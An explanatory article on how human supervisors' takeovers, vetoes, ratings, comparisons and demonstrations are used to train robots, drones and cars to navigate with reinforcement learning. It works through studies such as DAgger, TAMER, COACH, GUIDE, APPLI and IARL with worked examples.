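# Human interventions in reinforcement learning for robot navigation

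## What happens when a person steps in while a robot learns to navigate?

Human intervention in reinforcement learning for robot navigation means that a person supervises a robot while it learns to drive or fly by trial and error, and steps in when it goes wrong. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Errors are harmless in a video game, but a delivery robot that learns this way will hit walls and people unless something stops it. Its supervisor may take over the controls, demonstrate a route, block a dangerous command or rate what the robot did. These interventions help prevent crashes and also provide information about how the robot should behave. Researchers have run most of these experiments on ground robots, drones and road vehicles.

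In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled delivery robot in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. The positions of the obstacles varied, and people walked around, some straight across the robot's path. The robot had a camera that recorded colour and depth, but it had no information about its location. A neural network used the camera images to set the robot's speed and turning rate five times a second, while a person with a joystick watched.

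A few minutes into training, that robot might be rolling towards a box. The person waits to see whether it will turn. When it doesn't, they push the joystick to the left, half a metre short of the box. Their commands drive the wheels for two seconds (the *takeover*), and then they let go (the *handback*). The whole training run lasted 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision.

### The vocabulary, applied to the corridor

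The *state* is the information the robot uses to choose an action, in this case the last five camera frames, which cover one second. Strictly speaking, these frames are observations, since they don't show everything relevant, such as a person about to step out of a doorway. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that treating observations as the full state is a common simplification. The *action* is the pair of numbers for speed and turning. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, in this case the neural network, which starts untrained.

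The *reward* is the score. The corridor robot had none because its algorithm, PVP4Real, learns from takeovers alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one, so an engineer might give the robot +1 for every metre forward and −10 for a collision. Later rewards should count as well as the next one, though usually somewhat less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. With γ = 0.95, a collision two seconds (ten steps) ahead counts as about −6, and one ten seconds ahead as only −0.8.

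The *action value* or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the sum of discounted rewards the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Two metres from the box, "turn left" should have a higher value than "straight on". Algorithms commonly learn these values by moving the estimate of Q(s, a) after each step towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. A collision first lowers the value of the last action before impact. Repeated updates then carry the penalty back to earlier actions, eventually to the point where turning would still have helped.

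The training examples for these updates come from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps, many of them collected by earlier versions of the network. Algorithms that can train on such data are *off-policy*. Their main advantage, according to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that they reuse experience, so the robot has to collect less of it. *On-policy* algorithms assume that the current policy produced the data, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that training them from a replay buffer usually biases the result. When a person takes over with a joystick, the data come from that person's policy instead of the robot's. An off-policy algorithm can store these data like any other experience, but a standard on-policy algorithm has to be changed before it can use them.

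### Why not leave the robot alone?

Without a supervisor, the robot would have to learn about boxes by colliding with them. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of collisions needed to train a drone in the thousands, and few drones survive that many.

Even if a robot could crash without damage, learning by trial and error would take too long. Most algorithms need millions of interactions before the policy is usable, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), and collecting them wears out the hardware. At the corridor robot's five steps a second, one million steps takes 56 hours of nonstop driving. *SLAC* (2025) puts the number in the billions for popular algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, an on-policy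 method), and a billion steps at that rate would take more than six years. Peng and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated driver for 20 million steps, and it still crashed in roughly one episode in ten.

People also train robots in simulation, where crashes do no damage and time runs faster. This helps, but a policy that works in the simulator often does worse on the real machine, which is called the sim-to-real gap. *Real-DRL* (2025) describes the drop as significant and notes that more realistic simulators shrink the gap without closing it. The corridor is a difficult case because noisy camera images and the movements of passers-by are both hard to simulate.

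Someone also has to write the reward. The imaginary one above doesn't penalise passing a centimetre from someone's ankles at full speed. If the collision penalty is high enough, though, the robot scores best by standing still. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation, has examples of both kinds of failure. One robot takes a collision-free route through a flower bed, another cuts through a group of people, and an overcautious one stops and stays there. An engineer could add a reward term for each case but would have to think of the case first, while a person holding a joystick only has to recognise it.

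### Copying the person, and drifting off course

If a person can drive the robot down a corridor, the robot can learn from that person instead of by trial and error. In *behaviour cloning*, a network learns from recordings of the person driving, called *demonstrations*, to output the person's action in every recorded state. This method needs no reward and no exploration, and it can work well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a drone that learned to fly down a forest trail this way.

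A competent driver rarely shows the robot what to do after a mistake. Suppose the cloned policy steers slightly too far right. The robot is now closer to the wall than the person ever was, so the policy has no demonstrations from that position and may steer it closer still. *DART* (2017) describes an early self-driving car that steered towards the edge of the road in this way and could not recover. This mismatch between the states the robot meets and the states in its training data is called *covariate shift*.

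A cloned policy's errors can compound quickly. Suppose a corridor crossing takes 100 steps and the policy errs with probability 1% at each step while it stays in familiar states. If it recovered from every error at once, it would make one wrong move per crossing on average. If the first error left it lost for good, an average of about 37 of the 100 steps would be wrong. Doubling the corridor's length raises these figures to 2 and about 114 out of 200. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) summarises this result and the standard remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In DAgger, the robot drives, an expert gives the right action for the states it actually reaches, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. The error then grows only in proportion to the task's length.

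That guarantee has conditions. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger is no better than behavior cloning in the worst case. Its advantage appears when mistakes are recoverable, meaning that one wrong action does only limited harm if the expert takes over afterward. A robot may be able to recover from clipping a box, but not from driving off a loading dock. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that the reported benefits of interactive methods in practice may have causes other than task length.

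The corridor experiment included a cloned policy for comparison, trained on about 2,000 steps of demonstration. It made it down even an empty corridor in only 5 of 20 trials. It tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall, as expected under covariate shift. It also made emergency stops for no reason, which Peng and colleagues suspect happened because the network had learned to rely on irrelevant pixels that change with the lighting. Compounding error therefore probably explains only part of the failure.

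A takeover supplies much of what the demonstrations lack, because the robot reaches the box through its own mistakes and the person then shows it the way out from there. DAgger does something similar, but it can require the robot to continue into danger while the expert only labels the states. People find that labelling awkward, whereas in a takeover they simply drive the robot with a joystick.

### What a takeover does to the data

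While a person supervises training, the computer reads the camera every 0.2 seconds and uses the policy to choose an action. It sends that action to the wheels unless the person is intervening, in which case it sends the joystick command instead. The computer then stores the step in a buffer and updates the network using a batch of past steps drawn from that buffer.

*Behaviour policy* is the term for whatever actually chose the executed actions, and in this loop it is a mixture:

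behaviour policy = (1 − I(s)) × robot policy + I(s) × human policy

I(s) is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, so the formula switches between the two drivers' steering commands rather than averaging them. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same expression for their drones, except that the person intervenes with some probability in each state, so they may react to a situation once and let it pass the next time. *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) applies the same switch to simulated drones.

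Each pass through the loop leaves one record with five entries. The speeds below are invented, but the entries are those of the corridor run:

| Entry | Robot driving | During the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| State | Five frames, corridor clear | Five frames, box close ahead |
| Robot's proposed action | 0.8 m/s, straight on | 0.8 m/s, straight on |
| Human action | None | 0.3 m/s, turning left |
| Takeover flag I | 0 | 1 |
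| Next state | Frames after the robot's command | Frames after the person's command |

An algorithm that uses a reward would also store the reward. Peng and colleagues keep records of human takeovers and of the robot's own steps in separate buffers and draw equally from both, because the many uneventful steps could otherwise swamp the few takeovers. Arabneydi and colleagues also keep two buffers, but make the proportion drawn from the human one a tunable setting.

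In the right-hand column, the robot proposed driving straight on, but the wheels never received that command, and the next state followed from the person's turn. The data therefore don't show what the robot's action would have led to, only that the person stepped in because they judged that it would end in a collision. This is a problem for learning the action values described above, because a timely takeover prevents the collision that the −10 was supposed to punish. With a perfect supervisor the robot would never crash, so the algorithm has to learn about crashes from the takeovers. What it should learn from a takeover depends on why the person took over.

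### Danger, lack of progress, or taste

The most obvious interpretation of an intervention is that the robot was about to hit something, so its proposed action was bad and the person's was better. Even then, the danger can keep increasing after the person takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by drivers of cars with driver assistance. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the smallest time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. These cars were not learning, but the finding also matters for training data, because the first second or so of a rescue can contain the most dangerous states of the whole episode, attributed to the person.

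People also step in when a robot seems to be making little progress. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels and had one chance per tunnel to redirect it. Participants mentioned stalling, dead ends and returning to areas the robot had already explored. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, and their interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot covered compared with leaving it alone. The scenarios were designed around a robot that gets stuck or explores inefficiently, so the study cannot show how often people would step in because of danger.

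*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared the moments when eight people took over a simulated robot arm with the moments when they did not. The value of the arm's current action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same in both. The difference was that progress had flattened or reversed before a takeover. If navigation supervisors behave similarly, as the tunnel study suggests many do, then I(s) is a simplification, because the decision to intervene depends on the last several seconds and not only on the current state. Blaming the robot's latest action for a takeover would then often be a mistake. *Q-OIL* also found that participants' corrections were often worse than their demonstrations, which is a reason not to copy the corrections too closely.

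Third, the robot may have been doing fine, but the person wanted it to drive differently. This may well be the most common case for road vehicles. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) builds on a field study of a speed-control system in which drivers stepped in most often because of personal preference about speed on a free road. The same drivers corrected the car in some curves but not in similar ones. People tend to correct late and then overdo it, so the paper's algorithm shifts the start of a pedal correction up to three seconds earlier and averages the result with the system's original speed. With a ground robot, a person might use a joystick to show that they prefer to pass an obstacle on the left, and *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions* (2023)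 models this kind of input.

The takeover flag is 1 in all of these cases, so an algorithm that treats every takeover as a near-collision will teach the robot to avoid passing boxes on the right. A 0 is ambiguous too. *MILE* (2025) assumes that a person intervenes only when their own action seems better than the one they expect from the robot by enough to justify the effort. Under this model, a tired supervisor will let small faults pass, and the algorithm may treat the lack of a takeover as approval.

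One way to find out why a person took over is to ask them. In *APPLI*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) had the supervisor of a real wheeled robot label each takeover as it happened. Type A meant the robot was failing or about to collide, and type B meant it was safe but performing poorly, for instance crawling through open space. The takeovers were used to adjust the settings of a conventional planner, so this was not reinforcement learning. Using only the type A takeovers cut the average time around the course from 134 seconds to 77, and adding type B cut it to 71. There were only four takeovers, and both type A ones came when the robot was stuck, not about to collide: the planner could find no way forward and had begun rotating on the spot and backing up.

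## In what forms can a person guide the robot?

Besides takeovers, demonstrations, vetoes and ratings, a person can guide a learning robot by picking the better of two runs, setting an intermediate goal, or correcting the settings of a conventional planner. These methods differ in how much the robot learns from each input and in how much time and skill the person needs.

Counting bits gives a rough comparison of these forms of guidance. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that naming one of n possible actions supplies log₂(n) bits of information, while answering "right" or "wrong" supplies one. Suppose the corridor robot could choose among eight speeds and eight turning rates. Each joystick reading would select one of 64 commands and so supply six bits, and the ten readings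 of a two-second takeover would supply up to 60. The true figure is lower because someone holding a joystick to the left gives nearly the same command ten times.

### Driving the robot, or only stopping it

A demonstration gives the robot an action for every state along the route, even though much of the route may be easy. Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, trained a simulated car in city traffic. They began with 30 minutes of recorded driving, then let the car drive in supervised 15-minute sessions. A version that learned from everything recorded in those sessions needed the same amount of data every time and stopped improving after the first few rounds. Versions that learned from the supervisor's takeovers needed less data as the car got better.

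Takeovers in that experiment lasted four to six seconds on average, so the supervisor spent little time driving. Watching the robot between takeovers is the larger burden. A supervisor also needs enough skill to rescue the robot from a bad position, which can be harder than driving it well from the start.

With a veto, the person blocks a command without choosing another. The robot records the state and the blocked command, and learns that this command was unacceptable there. If the only options are left and right, a veto identifies the correct one, but with 64 options, 63 remain. The robot also needs a replacement for the blocked command. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing drone can't.

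Vetoing a robot's commands takes little skill but very fast reactions. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) reports that people's feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. The corridor robot issues a new command every 0.2 seconds, so a person can't veto single commands unless the robot waits for a response. This is one reason to train a classifier, or *blocker*, on the person's vetoes and let it block commands in their place.

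### Ratings, and what to do with them

*Evaluative feedback* requires even less from the person. They watch the robot and press one button for good behavior and another for bad. They don't need to know how to drive it. The robot stores each rating with the states and actions that came shortly before.

Treating the rating as a reward and maximising the sum can lead the robot into a loop. If a person praises the corridor robot whenever it turns away from a box, the robot can maximise its total praise by repeatedly turning towards the box and away again. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles and report that earlier researchers often ran into them.

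TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, avoids the loop by not adding up the ratings. It works in three steps:

1. When a rating arrives, the program spreads it over the states and actions of the recent past, to allow for the person's reaction time.
2. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the rating a person would give to action a in state s.
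3. In each new state, the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

TAMER relies on the person to look ahead, so it does not compute a discounted sum of future rewards. For example, the person might praise a turn two metres before a box because they can see that the robot would hit it by going straight. A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a neural network for Ĥ, the model that predicts the person's feedback, so that the robot can learn from camera images.

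TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same rating throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to cross a grid without stepping on certain squares, and found that ratings of the same step depended on what the dog had done before. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but included a detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

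Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average value of the actions the current policy would choose in state s, so the advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the robot's usual behaviour. Suppose that near the box, going straight has a value of −6, slowing down has a value of 1, and turning left has a value of 4. For a robot that always goes straight, V is −6, so slowing down has an advantage of +7. Once the robot has learned to turn left, V is 4, so slowing down has an advantage of −3 and turning left has an advantage of 0. Early in training, the person can therefore praise the robot for slowing down. Later they can criticise it for slowing down without contradicting themselves, and they can stop praising it for turning left.

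COACH uses the rating f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the adjustable weights of the policy, α is the learning rate, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Praise moves the weights in that direction, criticism moves them the other way, and silence leaves them alone. If ratings really equal advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve.

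The dog experiment doesn't fit this model perfectly. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. People seem to judge a robot partly against its past behaviour and partly against the behaviour they ultimately want.

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer rated the robot using game controller buttons worth −1, +1 and +4. The program applied each rating to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, in smaller shares, to the actions before that. The share halved with roughly every half second further back for the ±1 buttons, but took nearly four minutes to halve for the +4 button, so a single +4 press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

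With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and driving to a cylinder, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. For example, the trainer used a burst of rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. When the robot later received a single reward for staying still, it drove off, because TAMER had lowered its predicted rating for staying from a high total to a low one. With COACH, any praise makes an action more likely. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, and the program detected the ball and the cylinder through hand-built image features, so this is a demonstration and not a measured comparison.

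### GUIDE: ten minutes of continuous rating

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithms. Participants didn't press buttons. They moved a mouse pointer up and down a window while the robot, or here a simulated agent, was acting, and the program read off a rating at every step. The agent learned three tasks from images:

- Bowling, a modified Atari game.
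- Find Treasure, in which the agent searches a maze that it can see only in part.
- 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, in which it chases another agent through a maze.

In the two maze tasks the agent chooses where to go next and a simple planner takes it there. It gets +10 for reaching the target and −1 for every step, so an untrained agent gets almost no sign of whether it is on the right track. GUIDE fills this gap by adding the person's rating to the reward at each step:

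r = r(human) + r(environment)

DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, then maximises the discounted sum. MacGlashan and colleagues warn about treating ratings this way. The time penalty probably helps, because if ratings run from −1 to 1, constant praise only cancels the penalty, and the agent gains nothing by wandering about to collect more praise.

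In GUIDE, people rated the agent's behavior for up to ten minutes while a second network learned to predict their ratings from the states and actions. That network then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes of training. In the maze tasks, GUIDE reached a success rate up to 30% higher than DDPG without human ratings, and it matched DDPG's level in half the time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER that the team had adapted to continuous actions. In Bowling, the methods differed little.

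The 30% figure appears to come from the 15 participants who did best in a set of cognitive tests, though the average over all 50 was also well above DDPG. A reward that experts had designed for the maze tasks, based on exploration and distance to the target, served as an upper bound. The ratings were therefore mainly a source of frequent feedback for people who had no such reward. The tasks were also only moderately complex and entirely simulated, so participants did not have to worry about a crash while moving the mouse.

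The follow-up, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), started from a problem with the stand-in, a network that learns to predict a person's ratings even when they contradict each other. Ji and Chen found pairs of nearly identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had rated very differently. They suggest that people praise any exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal, which fits the dog experiment.

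Ji and Chen reused the ratings from the 50 GUIDE participants but compared them only within five-second windows, in which a person's standards should hardly change. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. The program marks the higher-rated behaviour in each pair as preferred, or calls it a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. With the 15 best-scoring participants, their method beat GUIDE on all three tasks during the training that continued after the people had left. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, but pooling the participants' judgements fixed this.

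The timing of feedback can also affect how well it reflects a person's sense of safety. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), people in virtual reality rated how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback whenever they chose, and others gave it when the system asked. The feedback people gave on their own initiative more closely matched how safe they reported feeling in a questionnaire afterwards.

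### Comparing two runs

A person can also make the comparison themselves, by watching two recorded runs and choosing the better one. The robot stores both runs and the choice. To turn many such choices into a reward, programs commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. If A scores three points more, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scoring function until these probabilities match the choices people made. The function can then serve as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

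Choosing between two runs is easy and needs no quick reactions, but it is slow. Two 30-second runs take a minute to watch and yield at most one bit of information. Somebody also has to decide which runs to show, and Coroiu and colleagues note that this selection can strongly affect the answers. The person sees the runs only after both have ended, so comparisons can't prevent a crash during training. They are better suited to questions of taste, such as whether the robot passed a pedestrian politely.

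### Is it better to rate the robot or to tell it what to do?

Bignold and colleagues compared evaluative and informative advice with 20 students who had no machine learning experience. The students advised the car in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up the hill. Ten students gave *evaluative* advice by approving or disapproving of the car's last action. The other ten gave *informative* advice by telling it to go left or right next. Both groups had half a second to respond at each step and could stop whenever they liked.

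The students who recommended actions kept going for more than twice as many steps, and their advice was nearly twice as accurate. They also gave advice at almost twice the rate, but the evidence for that difference is weaker. The paper sets its significance threshold at p = 0.1146, which is also the p-value of one of its own results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and number of steps are significant, but the difference in rate (p = 0.11) is not.

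Reaction time probably explains much of the gap in accuracy. If "go left" arrives one step late, it is usually still right, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. But a late "wrong" applies to a different action, since an untrained car picks its actions almost at random. The students who rated the car's actions also gave positive ratings 66% of the time, although the car was still learning.

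The result only partly applies to robots, because the experimenters had told everyone the solution in advance and there were only two directions to recommend. A supervisor who isn't sure how to get a robot out of a cluttered corner may still see that it is stuck, and then a rating is the only advice they can honestly give. When the person does know what to do, as with the box in the corridor, a takeover should be the better choice, since it is informative advice given through a joystick.

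### Subgoals, for people who react late

Reaction time also delays takeovers. In an example from Bi and colleagues, a simulated car leaves its lane several frames before the supervisor steers it back. A robot that copies the recording learns to steer back late, and it may also learn from the frames before the takeover to drift out of the lane.

Their solution is to learn where the person was heading as well as how they steered. They split the policy into two levels. The upper level uses the current image to predict a *subgoal*, a compact description of what the car should see k steps later. The lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. The person takes over as usual without having to specify subgoals. The program uses what the car saw k steps later as the subgoal for the earlier moment. By then, a slow supervisor and a quick one will probably have brought the car back to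 the same place in the lane, even though they steered differently.

This works only if k is neither too small nor too large. With k = 1, the subgoal is a quarter of a second away and the delay still distorts it. With k = 15, it is almost four seconds away, and the lower level can't find a way to reach it. Of the five values tested, k = 5, or 1.25 seconds, worked best.

The second part of the method, *backtracking*, rewrites the actions just before the takeover. Suppose the car was still driving correctly four steps before the takeover, with the wheel straight, and the person then steered to −0.8, on a scale where −1 is full left. If the program spaced the new values evenly, it would replace the three actions in between with −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, as if the person had begun to turn in time. The car that used both subgoals and backtracking drove the longest without needing help.

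All of this is imitation learning, without a reward. The "expert" was normally an automatic controller that steered the car, and a person took over when the car got stuck. Bi and colleagues then tested the method on a physical model truck among pedestrians, but only with backtracking, so the evidence for subgoals comes from simulation.

### Correcting the planner's settings

APPLI, the method whose supervisor labelled each takeover as a failure (type A) or merely poor driving (type B), keeps the robot's conventional planner. The planner repeatedly tries out possible speeds and turning rates in a short forward prediction and picks the one with the best score. The score depends on settings such as the top speed and the *inflation radius*, the margin that the planner adds around obstacles. Normally an expert tunes these by hand. Wang and colleagues let the program work them out from takeovers:

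1. The person stops the robot, drives it back to where the trouble began, and then drives through the difficult stretch correctly.
2. An optimiser searches for the settings θ with which the planner would have given nearly the same commands as the person. It minimises the sum of ‖a − G(x; θ)‖ over the recording, where a is the person's command and G(x; θ) is the planner's command for sensor data x.
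3. A classifier learns to recognise each stretch from the robot's laser scans.
4. When the robot drives alone, it uses the settings for the stretch it recognises. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.8, it goes back to the default settings.

The results are easy to interpret. The default top speed was 0.5 metres per second and the default inflation radius was 0.3 metres. The optimiser set about half that speed and a radius of only 0.02 metres after a takeover in a tight passage, and a top speed of 1.91 metres per second after one in open space. Driving the robot back before each correction also removes most of the reaction-time problem, but it takes longer and is hardly feasible for a drone about to hit a tree.

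On a real course that the robot had not seen in training, the average time fell from 109 seconds with the default settings to 71 with the type A takeovers and 59 with both types. Settings learned from a full demonstration took 62 seconds, slightly longer than those from the four short takeovers. Wang and colleagues think this is because the person drove too cautiously in places where the planner already did well. With only five runs per method and one of the authors as supervisor, the small gap would be weak evidence on its own. But in 300 simulated environments, the takeovers also beat the full demonstration in 31% of cases and lost in 3%.

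In the simulations, most of the benefit came from the type B takeovers. With both types, APPLI was significantly faster than the default settings in 44% of the environments and slower in 3%. With type A alone, where the supervisor steps in only to prevent failures, it was faster in 6%.

*APPL* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes related methods that choose the same planner's settings from a full demonstration, from ratings, or by reinforcement learning in simulation. It recommends ratings for people who can't take control of the robot. Because the planner still drives the robot, these methods need far less data than training a network from scratch, but the robot can only drive in ways that some combination of settings allows.

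### Several kinds of input at once

Arabneydi and colleagues combined rewards, actions and demonstrations in one system for a group of simulated drones that intercept enemy drones before they reach a protected area. The system has three layers: a human supervisor who can override the other two, a middle layer that assigns each drone to the nearest enemy, and a network that steers the drones. The network learns action values from the sum of the ordinary reward and the person's reward. A setting β controls how much the policy aims for high values and how much it copies the advised actions, ranging from pure imitation at β = 0 to aiming only for high values at β = 1.

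Drones that got advice during 10% of their training learned faster and won more often than drones that got none. Those that got advice during 20% did even better, with less variation between training runs. Drones that got advice 100% of the time, which is pure imitation, did badly in test situations because they had never explored for themselves. Three amounts of advice are too few to find the best one. The advice also combined actions and rewards, so the results don't show which of them helped.

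The advisers in training were a hand-written rule and an already trained agent, not people. A real person can get tired, bored or distracted, so 20% of their time might not work as well. A real person took part only in the tests. In one test, two of three enemy drones acted as decoys. They fooled the trained drones, which then stopped the attack with help from a human operator. In another, 50 trained drones, too many for an operator to steer by hand, defeated 100 attackers.

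### The channels side by side

| Channel | What the person does | What the robot records | What it can learn | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives the whole route beforehand | Sensor data and commands | Good actions, but only along that route | Driving time and skill |
| Takeover | Watches, then drives for a few seconds | Both drivers' commands and the takeover flag | Good actions where the robot was failing | Constant attention, driving skill |
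| Veto | Blocks a command | The state and the blocked command | One action to avoid | Constant attention, very fast reactions |
| Rating | Presses a button or moves a pointer | Recent states and actions with a score | Whether its behaviour was good, not what would be better | Attention, but no driving skill |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two finished runs | Both runs and the choice | At most one bit per pair | Time to watch both runs |
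| Subgoal | Takes over as usual | The current view and the view about a second later | Where to be, with less distortion from late reactions | Same as a takeover |
| Planner settings | Drives through a few difficult stretches, or rates | Sensor data with commands or scores | Which settings suit which kind of place | A few short drives, or attention for rating |

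## How can a takeover be used alongside a reward?

Suppose the corridor robot does have a reward, like the imaginary one described earlier. The robot drives straight at the box, the person steers it round, and for the next two seconds it collects points for smooth progress. The learning algorithm must then credit those points to an action. If it credits the action the robot proposed, the robot will learn to drive at boxes.

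PPO and many other algorithms learn by *policy gradient*. After each step they change the policy's weights in proportion to

Ψ · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Ψ estimates how much better things went than expected. The rest of the formula, as in COACH, is the direction that makes action a more likely. The formula assumes that the policy chose a, but during a takeover the person chooses the action. If a is the robot's proposal, the formula credits that proposal with the results of the person's steering. If a is the person's command, the formula divides by the probability that the robot would have chosen it, which may be so close to zero that a single takeover could disrupt the whole policy.

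### IARL: penalty, mask and imitation

An early solution for navigation is IARL (Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning), which Wang and colleagues developed in 2018 for the drones mentioned earlier. It adapts PPO, and begins by charging the drone for takeovers:

r_mix = r − g × b

Here g is the takeover flag (called I above) and b is a fixed penalty. The drone's ordinary reward depended on its speed. It earned the most, 7 points per step, by flying towards the goal at 0.2 metres per second, and 5 by hovering. Wang and colleagues set b to 5, so even a step of perfect flying by the supervisor earned only 2 points, less than hovering.

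The discount factor was 0.96, so a penalty of 5 two steps ahead lowers the present return by 5 × 0.96², or about 4.6. The same penalty twenty steps (two seconds) ahead still lowers it by 2.2. The drone receives this penalty at every step of a takeover, so a one-second rescue that starts two steps from now lowers the return by about 39. This teaches the drone to turn away early, without ever hitting anything.

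IARL also *masks* the takeover steps, meaning that it leaves them out of the policy gradient. To justify this, Wang and colleagues start from the mixture of robot and human policies described earlier, in which the person acts with probability G(s). The person's part doesn't depend on the drone's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. What remains is the usual update multiplied by

K = (1 − G(s)) · π(a | s) / π_mix(a | s)

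K is the probability that the executed action came from the drone. It is 0 in states where the person always takes over and 1 where they never do. The program can't know G(s), so it uses 1 − g instead, which removes the takeover steps and keeps all the others. Wang and colleagues warn that this approximation can be far off in states where the person intervenes only some of the time, though the errors were acceptable in their experiments. The network that estimates future rewards still learns from every step, including takeovers, so the penalties can count against the actions that led to the takeover.

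With masking alone, the policy learns nothing about what to do once a takeover has begun. IARL therefore adds behaviour cloning for those steps, and minimises

−Σ(g=0) Ψ · log π(a | s) + α · Σ(g=1) ‖μ(s) − a_human‖²

where μ(s) is the network's command without exploration noise. The first sum covers the steps the drone flew and the second covers the steps the person flew. The weight α, set to 2, determines how much the imitation counts.

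### The drone without its supervisor

Wang and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated 10 by 10 metre area with randomly scattered walls and buckets. They used 90 layouts for training and 10 for testing. Each method trained on 1 million frames, about 28 hours of flying.

The supervisor was a simulated expert. To build it, people first used a keyboard to rescue a half-trained drone, and a classifier learned from 50,000 frames of this when to take over. A path planner that knew the whole map then did the flying. In the final tests, each drone flew alone:

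| Method | What the drone learned from | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Recordings of the expert flying | 40% |
| DAgger | The expert's answers in states the drone reached | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | The reward and its own collisions | 22.5% |
| IARL without imitation | The reward and takeover penalties | 42% |
| IARL with imitation | The reward, penalties and the expert's commands | 0% |

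The 42% comes from the masking. With the expert present, this drone did reasonably well because it had learned to avoid many takeovers and the expert handled the rest. But the expert had done most of the flying close to obstacles, and the mask removed those steps from training, so the drone had hardly any training for such places when it strayed into them on its own. Training the drone to imitate the expert's escapes filled this gap.

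The drone trained with PPO took riskier routes than the one trained with IARL. In one dead end, the PPO drone stopped and stayed there, while the drones trained with DAgger and IARL found a way out. It may have stayed partly because hovering earned 5 of the 7 available points.

The 0% collision rate is less impressive than it looks, because ten test layouts are too few to rule out a rate of a few percent. The simulated expert also missed about 5% of collisions, and Wang and colleagues dropped those episodes from IARL's training so that the drone would learn only from takeovers. On a real drone, each missed collision would have been a crash.

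Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone, 38 centimetres across, to fly between foam-board pillars. It started with the networks from the simulation, which they had fine-tuned on 100,000 frames of human flying. A person with a remote control supervised it. The share of time the person spent in control fell substantially but, unlike in the simulation, didn't drop below 1%.

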